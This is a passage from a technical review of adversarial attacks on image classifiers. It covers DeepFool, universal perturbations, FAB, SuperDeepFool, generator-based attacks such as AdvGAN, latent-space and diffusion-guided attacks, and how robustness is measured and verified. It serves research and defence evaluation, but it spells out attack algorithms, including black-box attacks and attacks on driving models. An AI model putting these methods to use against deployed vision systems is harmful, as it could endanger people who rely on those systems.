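Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this result to overly large FGSM perturbations. A large enough change can make a handwritten 1 look like a 7 even to a person, and training the network to call it a 1 then teaches it a mistake. To test this explanation, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training. The resulting networks were less robust, which supports the explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a small improvement in test error with FGSM training, so the result does not show that such training is harmful in general. They had made fresh examples at every step and mixed in clean images, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this different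 set-up.

A bigger problem is that they measured robustness with DeepFool itself. A longer DeepFool perturbation can mean that the boundary has moved away from the images, or that DeepFool has become worse at finding it. Their last experiment shows that testing with the attack used for training can be misleading. They trained Network in Network on FGSM examples at a lower learning rate and measured its robustness with both attacks. FGSM overestimated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass, which DeepFool detected. They present this as a reason to measure with an accurate attack, but it is equally a reason not to test a defence only with the attack used to train it.

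### One perturbation for many images

DeepFool also made it practical to search for a single perturbation that fools a network on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) start with a perturbation v of zero and go through a set of training images. Whenever adding v fails to change the network's label for an image, they run DeepFool from the altered image and add the result to v. If v exceeds a size limit, they project it back to the closest perturbation within the limit. They go through the images repeatedly until v changes the labels of a chosen share of them.

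They built v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L∞ limit of 10 brightness steps out of 255, and tested it on 50,000 other images. Adding v changed the label of 93.7% of them on VGG-F, 84.0% on ResNet-152 and 78.9% on GoogLeNet. These figures include images that the network had already misclassified. For GoogLeNet, 500 training images were enough to change over 30% of the labels, although 500 images cannot cover all 1,000 classes.

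A universal perturbation has to be much larger than one made for a single image. With its L2 norm limited to 2,000, v changed CaffeNet's label for about 85% of images. That limit is 4% of the average ImageNet image's norm of about 50,000, roughly fifteen times the 0.27% that DeepFool needed on CaffeNet. But the attacker does not have to compute anything when a new image arrives, which would suit an attack on a camera that takes many images per second.

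Universal perturbations also transfer between networks. The one made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the five other networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. Training against these perturbations gave little protection. After five training passes with universal perturbations added to about half the images, a newly computed one still changed 76.2% of VGG-F's labels. After a second round of training, the figure was 80.0%.

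The researchers explain these results by the shape of the decision boundary. A minimal perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so they used DeepFool to find this direction for many images. Most of the directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random perturbation with a norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of labels. A random perturbation of the same norm within a 100-dimensional subspace fitted to these directions changed 38%, on images that were not used to fit the subspace. The boundaries around different images therefore have much in common, though the choice of direction within the subspace still accounts for more than half of the 85%.

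### Attacks that find smaller perturbations

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, even if a much closer adversarial example exists. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep its linearised boundaries but change the search around them. Their attack, FAB, differs in four main ways:

- It takes the limits on pixel values into account when it computes a step. DeepFool ignores them and clips the pixels afterwards, which can leave the point short of the linearised boundary.
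- It pulls each step towards the original image.
- After finding an adversarial example, it goes a tenth of the way back to the original and continues searching.
- It can restart from random points nearby, and it finishes with a search along the line between the best example and the original.

The curved example shows why the pull towards the original input helps. At (0.8, 0.4), the linearised boundary is the line 1.6x₁ + x₂ = 1.64. DeepFool moves to the point on this line nearest to (0.8, 0.4), which gives a total perturbation of length 0.2447. The point on the line nearest to the original input is 0.2438 away from that input, which equals the true minimum distance to four decimal places. FAB takes a weighted average of the two points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein limit the weight of the second point to 0.1, because the linear approximation is reliable only close to the current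 point.

The table gives the average L2 norm of the successful perturbations that each attack found.

| Network | DeepFool | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, adversarial training in L∞ | 4.95 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, adversarial training in L2 | 3.10 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in L∞ | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in L2 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

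On CIFAR-10, DeepFool overestimates the distance by about a third on all three networks, so its comparison between them is still roughly right. On MNIST, adversarial training in L∞ appears to more than quadruple the L2 distance to the boundary when measured with DeepFool, but the increase is 12% when measured with FAB. With an L2 budget of 2, the adversarially trained network appears to have a robust accuracy of 91.6% under DeepFool, but it has 0.2% under FAB with 100 restarts. A similar error could have inflated the results of the 2015 training experiment, though nobody has shown that it did.

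FAB is accurate but slow, since it runs for 100 or more iterations and often restarts. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues looked for a faster way to correct DeepFool. On ResNet-18, they found that DeepFool's perturbations usually still worked when shortened slightly, and that the success rate dropped sharply only at around 90% of the full length. The perturbations were also not perpendicular to the decision boundary, as the shortest ones would be. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular averaged 0.89 for a small LeNet, where 1 would mean exact alignment, and 0.14 for ResNet-18, which corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees.

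Their attack, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes and then corrects the direction. It takes the gradient at the adversarial example and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r \cdot \nabla f(x+r)}{\|\nabla f(x+r)\|_2^2}\, \nabla f(x+r)$$

If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, DeepFool runs again from there. In the curved example, without the factor of 1.02, the correction reduces the length from 0.2447 to 0.2436, slightly too short to change the label. One more DeepFool step brings it to 0.24383, and the true minimum is 0.24382.

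The gain is much greater on large networks. The next table shows the median L2 norm, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets. It includes the attack that Carlini and Wagner developed from L-BFGS.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.21 (82,667) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
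| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 1.17 (52,000) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool's perturbations are 65 to 71% smaller than DeepFool's on the ordinary networks and 41% smaller on the adversarially trained one, and it computes less than twice as many gradients. On the ordinary ResNet-50, a perturbation with a norm of 0.09 changes each of the 150,528 input values by an average of about a sixteenth of a brightness step. Rounding to whole steps would remove most of this change, so such a perturbation is more useful for measuring the distance to the decision boundary than as an attack.

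Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also trained on minimal perturbations, and tested the result better than was done in 2015. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool examples and used five attacks to compare it with a network trained on examples from another minimum-perturbation attack. Four of the attacks needed median perturbations 37 to 49% longer on the SuperDeepFool-trained network, and the fifth showed no difference. SuperDeepFool itself found the shortest perturbations on that network, so the training had not simply taught the network to resist that one attack.

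No attack finds the smallest perturbation every time. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, SuperDeepFool found perturbations with a median size of 1.37 using 52 gradient computations, while ALMA, a slower attack, reached 1.26 using 1,000. DeepFool's median was 5.31, and it failed on 6.6% of the images. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore run several minimum-perturbation attacks on each image and keep the smallest result, which is still an upper bound on the true minimum distance.

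## Attacks made by generative models

The attacks described so far use the target network's gradients to search for a perturbation, usually starting over for each image. A generative model learns from examples to produce new data. An attacker can instead train one to output a perturbation for any image in a single pass, or use one to make a new image that the target network gets wrong.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

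Many of these attacks use a GAN. Its generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image, and its discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is real. The original objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Training alternates between the two networks. The first step adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this quantity, using a batch of real and generated images. The second step holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's weights to lower it. The gradient for the second step passes back through the discriminator to the generated image, and from there into the generator.

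The best possible discriminator scores each kind of image by dividing that kind's frequency among real images by the sum of its frequencies among real and generated images. If slanted sevens are three times as common among real digits as among generated ones, the discriminator outputs 0.75 for them, so the generator benefits from producing more. Once the two distributions match, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image.

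The adversary in a GAN is the discriminator, which competes with the generator only during training, whereas the adversary in an adversarial attack is a person who wants a model to make a mistake. Once trained, the generator produces ordinary-looking images that are not designed to mislead a classifier.

Citations add to the confusion, because "Goodfellow et al. 2014" can mean either *Generative adversarial nets*, which introduced the GAN, or the FGSM paper. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) cites them as 2014a and 2014b, while Xiao and colleagues date the FGSM paper to 2015, the year of its conference. The AdvGAN paper also uses "adversarial" in both senses within a page. It calls the discriminator's term the "adversarial loss" but writes L_adv for the term that makes the target network fail. *Yes, we GAN* (2019), a review of "adversarial techniques" for autonomous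 driving, discusses inputs that fool a model separately from a GAN that adds dirt to camera images.

### A GAN that attacks nothing

In *GAN Augmentation*, Bowles, Chen and colleagues (2018) use the word only in the first sense. They wanted to enlarge small collections of brain scans used to train segmentation networks, which mark the pixels that belong to a given structure. Experts have to label such scans by hand, so training data are scarce and expensive.

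They trained a GAN on 80,000 patches of 128 by 128 pixels. Each patch contained both the scan and the expert's markings, so the generator learned to produce a new image together with its label. They then added generated patches to the real ones and trained the segmentation network on the mixture. The measure of success was the Dice coefficient, which compares the pixels A marked by the network with the pixels B marked by the expert:

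$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the network marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 120 and they agree on 88, the coefficient is 176/220, or 80%. The table gives average results for finding the fluid around the brain in CT scans and white matter lesions in MR scans. The percentages in the last two column headings are the amounts of synthetic data relative to the real data.

| Scans and network | Real data used | No synthetic data | +50% | +100% |
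|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, UNet | 10% | 76.9 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| CT, UNet | 50% | 86.0 | 87.3 | 86.9 |
| CT, UNet | 100% | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| CT, Residual UNet | 10% | 72.5 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| CT, Residual UNet | 100% | 86.8 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| MR, DeepMedic | 10% | 52.2 | 57.2 | 55.7 |
| MR, DeepMedic | 50% | 61.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |
| MR, DeepMedic | 100% | 66.0 | 65.5 | 64.8 |

Bowles and colleagues report gains of 1 to 5 percentage points under different conditions, with the largest where real data were scarcest. With all the MR scans, synthetic data lowered the result by up to 1.2 points. They write that synthetic data never made the CT results worse, although the Residual UNet lost half a point with the full data, which is within the variation between runs. Rotating the scans helped more than the GAN did. With a tenth of the CT data, rotation raised the UNet's result from 75.1 to 76.9, the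 GAN raised it to 76.3, and the two together raised it to 78.4.

The synthetic scans in this work are meant to make the segmentation more accurate. The work does not include an attack on a network, although its title could suggest one. The only adversary is the discriminator.

### A network that writes the perturbation

Turning a generator into an attack requires a different training signal. Baluja and Fischer trained a network g, which they call an Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN), to convert any image x into a version that a fixed target network f assigns to a chosen class l. An ATN is not a GAN, because it has no discriminator. Its weights minimise a sum over the training images:

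$$\sum_x \; \beta\,\|g(x) - x\|_2 + \|f(g(x)) - r(f(x),\, l)\|_2$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second pulls the target network's output towards a modified version of its original output. The function r computes this version by setting the probability of class l to α times the highest probability, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the target network gives an image of a 3 the probabilities 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 7, and the attacker wants a 7. With α = 1.5, the value used in the paper, the figure for 7 becomes 1.20, and rescaling gives 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. The other classes keep their order, so the ATN has to change the image less than if the goal were a probability of 1 for the 7.

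The target network's weights stay frozen, but the gradient passes back through that network to the ATN. Training needs no labels because it uses the target network's own outputs instead.

The objective closely resembles the penalty that Szegedy and colleagues minimised with L-BFGS, with β in place of their constant c. L-BFGS solves for one perturbation at a time, whereas the ATN learns a rule that produces all of them. Baluja and Fischer compare this to artistic style transfer, where researchers had replaced slow per-image optimisation with a network trained to imitate its results.

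They trained a separate ATN for each of the ten MNIST digits and tried three designs. The table shows how often the target network output the intended wrong digit, averaged over the ten target digits.

| ATN design | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, then fully connected layers | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional, then deconvolutional layers | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

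Lowering β raises the success rate but distorts the digits more. At the strictest setting, one of the displayed pairs, a 0 meant to be classified as a 1, had no successful example. The L-BFGS attack can lower the penalty for an image that is hard to attack, but an ATN applies the same trade-off to every image.

The results also depend heavily on the network used in training. That network misread the digits as the intended target in 82.5% of attempts, but four others did so in only 7.7 to 28.9%. The rate was 15.7% for one that differed from the training network only in its random starting weights. These figures exclude digits misread as something other than the target, so an untargeted count would be higher. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, transfer improves if the ATN trains against several networks at once and averages their gradients. *Threat of Adversarial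 Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that a similar attacker network by Hayes and Danezis, designed for black-box attacks, reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77% on MNIST and from 91.4% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10.

### AdvGAN's three losses

AdvGAN adds a discriminator, because Xiao and colleagues doubted that a small L2 norm alone makes an image look real. Its generator takes an image x instead of random numbers and outputs a perturbation G(x). The adversarial example is x + G(x), and the training loss has three terms:

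$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{loss}_f(x + G(x),\, l)\right]}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(x + G(x)))\right]}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max(0,\, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\right]}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}}$$

- L_adv falls as the target network f moves towards the attacker's class l. The experiments use a loss from Carlini and Wagner, the gap between the highest rival logit and the logit for l, and count it as zero once l is ahead.
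- L_GAN is the GAN objective, with the altered image in place of one made from random numbers. It penalises perturbations that the discriminator can detect.
- L_hinge limits the size of the perturbation. With a bound c of 2, a perturbation of length 2.5 costs 0.5 and one of length 1.5 costs nothing, so the generator gains nothing by shrinking it further.

One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images, run them through the generator and add the resulting perturbations.
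2. Update the discriminator so that it separates the altered images from the originals more accurately.
3. Run the altered images through the target network and the discriminator, and compute the total loss.
4. Pass the gradient back to the generator and update only its weights.

Once the generative model is trained, the attacker no longer needs the target network, which Xiao and colleagues call a semi-whitebox attack. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a security survey, lists generative models as one of three kinds of white-box attack, alongside gradient-based and optimisation-based ones, but this classification is accurate only for the training stage.

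Xiao and colleagues tested what each loss term contributes by training versions of the generator on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3. With L_adv and a plain L2 penalty, which resembles the ATN objective, the attack succeeded on 86.2% of images. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. The last gain is unexpected because the discriminator restricts what the generator may do. Xiao and colleagues suggest that perturbed images closer to real ones may be more effective, but the gain could also come from the discriminator's effect on training, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

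### Attacking a copy of a black box

If the attacker can only query the target, they cannot compute the gradient of L_adv through it. Xiao and colleagues therefore train a local copy, called a distilled network, to reproduce the target's outputs, and attack the copy. In the static version, the copy learns only from ordinary images, so its outputs may differ from the target's on the altered images used in the attack. In the dynamic version, the attacker repeatedly updates the generator against the current copy, then sends the newly altered images to the target and trains the copy on the target's outputs.

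| Target network | Success with a static copy | Success with a dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static copy used the architecture of model C, which probably explains why it did best against that model. With the dynamic copy, matching the target's architecture matters much less, but the attacker has to keep querying the target throughout training.

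Success rates drop steeply against defended networks. Xiao and colleagues made examples for ordinary networks and tested them on adversarially trained versions. AdvGAN succeeded on 5.6 to 18.7% of MNIST images and 13.9 to 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images. It had higher success rates than FGSM and an optimisation-based attack in all but one comparison. The exception was model B with iterative adversarial training, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%. These results measure transfer from undefended networks, so they give little indication of how well AdvGAN would work if an attacker trained the generator against the defence.

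### What 92.76% means

According to the abstract of the AdvGAN paper, the attack took first place in a public MNIST challenge "with 92.76% accuracy". This figure is the accuracy the defended network retained under attack, so a lower number is better for the attacker. It is easy to misread as the attack's success rate because it comes straight after a claim about high attack success rates.

The paper's white-box results on the same challenge show this. The network's accuracy was 95.23% under FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks, 93.66% under PGD, 91.69% under the optimisation-based attack and 88.93% under AdvGAN, which the paper calls the best result. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to AdvGAN, uses accuracy in the same way and says explicitly that a lower value means a stronger attack.

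The challenge network misclassified 7.24% of the images under the black-box version of AdvGAN and 11.07% under the white-box version. Both figures may include digits that the network would have misread without an attack. The network had been trained on adversarial examples, so it still classified about nine in ten images correctly even under a winning attack.

### Do the images look real?

Xiao and colleagues also attacked Inception v3 with 100 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01. The model assigned every altered photograph to its randomly chosen target class. Fifty online workers then saw pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds each and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered photograph in 49.4% of 500 choices, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

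This is good evidence that people can't tell the photographs apart, but not that the discriminator is responsible. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps. An FGSM perturbation of the same size might also have gone unnoticed, but the study did not include one.

Later work changes the generator's input or its task. *AdvGAN++* (2019) starts from features in a network's inner layers instead of the whole image, on the grounds that these features are easier to disturb. *AI-GAN* (2020) lets the attacker choose the target class for each image and extends the attack to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Jiang and colleagues train a second generator that tries to remove the perturbation, with a loss requiring that the original image be restored after the perturbation is added and then removed. Researchers have also applied AdvGAN to driving models.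 *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) describes it as apparently the most dangerous of five attacks. *PhysGAN* (2019) generates a single example meant to mislead a driving model along a whole trajectory.

### Searching the generator's input space

In a second kind of attack, the generative model is trained only to produce realistic images, with no information about the target network. The attacker then searches the images the model can produce for one that the target gets wrong.

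Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, begin by training a GAN on unlabelled images. They then train a third network, the inverter I, to do the reverse of the generator and find a latent vector for a given image. The attack looks for the nearest latent vector whose image changes the target's answer:

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\, \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

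The attacker again solves the minimum-perturbation problem, but measures the distance between latent vectors instead of between pixels. A small step in the latent space may thicken one stroke of a digit or narrow a building. This can change many pixels considerably, so the result is an unrestricted adversarial example.

The search uses only the target's predictions. In each round, it draws 5,000 random latent vectors around I(x), turns them into images and submits these to the target. If no prediction changes, it widens the radius by 0.01 and tries again. Otherwise, it keeps the successful vector nearest to I(x). If that vector is at a distance of 0.5, the search takes about 50 rounds and 250,000 images. Another version starts with a wide radius and repeatedly narrows it, and is about four times as fast.

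Because the attack needs no gradients, it also works on models that have none. One of the targets was a random forest, a vote among decision trees. Its output stays constant until an input value crosses a threshold, so FGSM and DeepFool have no gradient to use. The forest had an accuracy of 90.45% on MNIST, and the second target, a LeNet, had 98.71%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the forest was less robust because the images that fooled it looked closer to the originals than those that fooled the LeNet. The altered digits can also show which features a model relies on. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made the LeNet classify it as a 3.

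The method extends to text, where adding faint noise makes no sense. Given the premise that a man in jean shorts is grilling, a classifier correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" a contradiction. A small step in the latent space changed the sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", which the classifier labeled as implied by the premise.

*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) replaces the random sampling with gradient descent in the latent space, so the attacker again needs the target's gradients. It reports perceptually smaller changes than an earlier latent-space attack and uses larger images (128 by 128 pixels). The same paper describes Defense-GAN, a defence based on a similar idea, which replaces every incoming image with an approximation that its GAN can produce, to try to remove the perturbation. Other researchers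 broke this defence by optimising in the latent space while keeping the result within a limit on pixel changes.

### When the correct answer moves

The formula used by Zhao and colleagues requires the target classifier's answer to change, but the new answer doesn't have to be wrong. Suppose that increasing a single latent number gradually turns a church into a tower, and that people start calling the building a tower at 0.5. If a search starts from a church at 0.1 and the classifier switches at 0.4, the search returns an adversarial example, because people still see a church. If the classifier switches at 0.6 instead, the search reports success even though people also call that image a tower and the classifier is right.

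The church and tower experiment comes close to this problem. To get images classified as towers, the attack sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. These changes make the picture easier to interpret, but they also make it more like a tower. The classifier's test accuracy was only 71.3% on two classes, so errors near an ordinary photograph are also unsurprising. Zhao and colleagues, who had people evaluate their examples, describe them as natural and legible, but a legible image can still show a different class from the original.

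Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) address the label more directly in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They generate images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. Their generator takes a class and a latent vector, so the attacker can specify the digit 3 and then search for a latent vector whose image the target model classifies as something else. Two additional loss terms keep the latent vector near its random starting point and penalise images that a classifier trained as part of the GAN does not recognise as a 3.

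That classifier is also a neural network and can make the same mistake as the target. Song and colleagues therefore asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing service, to label the images to check that they showed the requested class. They report that their examples, which covered digits, house numbers and faces, could get past both adversarial training and defences with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantees still hold, because they cover only images within a fixed distance of an original.

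### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model produces an image in many small steps instead of one. For training, the trainer mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise n:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\; n$$

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where the image is almost entirely noise. For example, when aₜ = 0.64, the image is scaled by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. A network receives xₜ and the step number and learns to predict the noise. Since xₜ and aₜ are known, the predicted noise also gives an estimate of the clean image.

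To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse. At each one, the network predicts the noise, and the program uses this prediction to compute a slightly cleaner average image μ(xₜ). It then adds a small amount of fresh noise with standard deviation σₜ. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, showed how a classifier can steer this process towards a class l:

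$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_x \log p_f(l \mid x) + \sigma_t n$$

The middle term is the only change to the ordinary step. It contains the input gradient of the log-probability that the classifier f gives to class l, evaluated near the current image, and s sets the term's strength. The log-probability is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so this is the same gradient that targeted FGSM uses, but here it keeps its magnitudes and is applied in small amounts at every step. The factor σₜ² follows from Bayes' rule. An ordinary step samples from a bell curve centred on μ(xₜ). Multiplying that curve by the classifier's probability for l, approximated as an exponential, moves its centre by σₜ² times the gradient.

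Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier's gradient to make a diffusion model's images fit their intended class better. An attacker can request one class from the diffusion model, such as a church, and use the target network's gradient for another, such as a tower. Each step then moves the image towards a convincing church that the target classifies as a tower. AdvDiff, a 2023 method by Dai, Liang and Xiao, uses this kind of guidance.

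In the toy classifier, suppose a late step has an average image of (0.6, 0.5), where the score is 1.0, and σₜ is 0.1. The gradient of the log-probability for class B is (−2.19, −2.92). With s = 1, the guidance moves the image by (−0.022, −0.029) and the score falls to 0.82. With s = 5, the score falls to 0.09 in one step, and another such step would normally cross the boundary. The diffusion model may partly undo each change if the new image no longer looks like a typical member of class A. It undoes too much when s is small, but a large s can produce strange images or ones that really belong to class B.

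The target network has usually not been trained on noisy images, so its gradients in the early denoising steps may be meaningless. An attacker can apply the guidance only in the last steps, or give the target an estimate of the clean image instead of the noisy one. Computing the exact gradient for the second option takes more computation and memory, because the gradient must also pass back through the diffusion model. Starting from a photograph with moderate noise added, instead of from pure noise, keeps the result closer to a known original.

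### Cost and the label problem

The time a trained generator saves depends on the attack it replaces. At the FGSM speed that Xiao and colleagues measured, an attacker who spends an hour training AdvGAN must process at least 60 million images before the total time falls below that of FGSM. The optimisation-based attack took over three hours per 1,000 images, so AdvGAN makes up for an hour of training after about 330 images. AdvGAN's practical advantages over FGSM are a higher success rate and independence from the target network.

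| | Trained perturbation generator | Latent-space search | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before the attack | A generator for each target network and, in the basic versions, for each target class | A GAN and possibly an inverter, reusable against any target | A diffusion model, reusable against any target |
| Work per input | One pass through the generator | Thousands of queries per round, or repeated gradients | Many denoising steps, with a classifier gradient at each guided step |
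| Access to the target | Gradients or queries during training, none afterwards | Answers alone are enough for random search | Gradients of the target or a substitute |
| Correct label | That of the original image, if the perturbation is small | Uncertain, because the content changes | Uncertain, although the requested class is known |

Training a GAN on images of moderate size takes considerable computation by itself. The GAN that Bowles and colleagues used for their scans took 36 hours to train on a single graphics card. They also depended on generated labels, and a wrong label would teach the segmentation network a mistake. In an attack, a wrong label would instead make the target look less robust than it is.

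Poor image quality can similarly inflate an attack's score. In *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, Areia (2025) trained generative models on images perturbed by four existing attacks, including FGSM and universal perturbations, to produce new adversarial images on demand. A standard GAN with an added encoder fooled classifiers up to 91.21% of the time, but its images were poor. A second design, MOSA-GAN, which treats attack success and image quality as separate training objectives, reached 89.63% with much better images. Its success rate fell slightly when defences were in place.

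MOSA-GAN's loss of 1.58 points is small and may not be a real loss, because a classifier can fail on a badly distorted picture when little of the original object is left, and a person might fail on it too. Areia measured quality with two automatic scores. LPIPS measures how different two images look, with 0 meaning no difference, and its best value was 0.23. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and its best value was 0.25. Neither score identifies what a picture shows, so a person still has to look at the images to decide how many of the classifiers' answers were wrong.

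## What a test with these attacks shows

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the altered image through the network, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists. Most published robustness figures count failed attacks, so their reliability depends on how well the attack searches.

### Upper and lower bounds

Attacks give an upper bound on the distance d from an image to the decision boundary, and proofs give a lower one. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation r, and verification proves that no perturbation smaller than ρ changes the answer, then

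$$\rho \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \|r\|$$

For a whole test set at a fixed perturbation budget, the true robust accuracy also lies between the share of images proved robust and the share that survive the attack. A better attack or proof can only narrow this range.

The simplest verification method tracks the range of values that each unit can take. For the toy classifier with input (0.6, 0.5) and an L∞ budget of 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible score is 1.5 + 1.6 − 2.8 = 0.3, so no attack within this budget can change the answer.

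With several layers, the ranges become too wide because the method ignores how units depend on one another. Suppose two hidden units both equal x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The score is always 0.1, but the method calculates a minimum of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the proof fails even though no adversarial example exists.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but also much less accurate. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, includes a five-layer network trained for this purpose on CIFAR-10. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, a proof covers 32.24% of the test images and the attacks fail on 32.64%, so the network's true robust accuracy is known to within 40 of the 10,000 images. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.78% for an ordinary network on the same list.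 The networks at the top of the ranking are much more accurate, but their robustness figures are only upper bounds.

### Training that defeats one attack

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) showed in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* how a network can learn to resist one search method without becoming much more robust. They compared the L-BFGS attack with their own search, which relies on a ReLU network being exactly linear in a region around each image. Their method searches that region for the nearest input that the network assigns to the image's second-highest-scoring class. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The resulting distance is still only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because a closer one may lie outside the region or belong to another class.

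They trained a LeNet on MNIST, then continued training it for two rounds with examples from one of the two searches. The table shows the share of test images for which each search found an adversarial example within 20 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Network | Found by L-BFGS | Found by linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained further on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
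| Trained further on linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on L-BFGS examples removed a quarter of the vulnerable images when measured with L-BFGS, but less than 3% when measured with linear programming. The fall from 7.15% to 5.03% in the last row has the same weakness as the first result, because the same search was used for both training and measurement. The independent evidence for that network is the smaller fall from 1.32% to 1.12%.

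FGSM would have been even more misleading. With the same budget, it found an adversarial example for one of the 10,000 test images, whereas linear programming found them for 715. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported error rates near 90% on MNIST, but with a budget more than three times as large and on a different network.

### Defensive distillation and vanishing gradients

Defensive distillation was a more serious case, because it appeared to stop every attack then in use. The method divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax function. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Training has four steps:

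1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives to every class for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

In the original tests on MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the size of the logits. At T = 100, the distilled network has to make its logits about 100 times larger during training to compensate for the division by T. In their measurements, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Without the division, the softmax function turns such large logits into probabilities that a computer rounds to 0 or 1.

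The toy classifier shows what this does to an attack. For the input (0.6, 0.5), the score is 1.0 and the gradient of the loss is (−0.81, −1.08). Multiplying the whole score function by 100 changes no label and leaves the boundary where it was, 0.2 away in L2. But the score is now 100, and the gradient of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{1 + e^{100}}\,(300,\, 400) \approx (-1.1 \times 10^{-41},\; -1.5 \times 10^{-41})$$

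FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so even this gradient would be enough in exact arithmetic. But a computer using the usual 32-bit format rounds the probability of class A to exactly 1. If it computes the gradient from 1 minus that probability, the result is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged, which is the simplest form of gradient masking.

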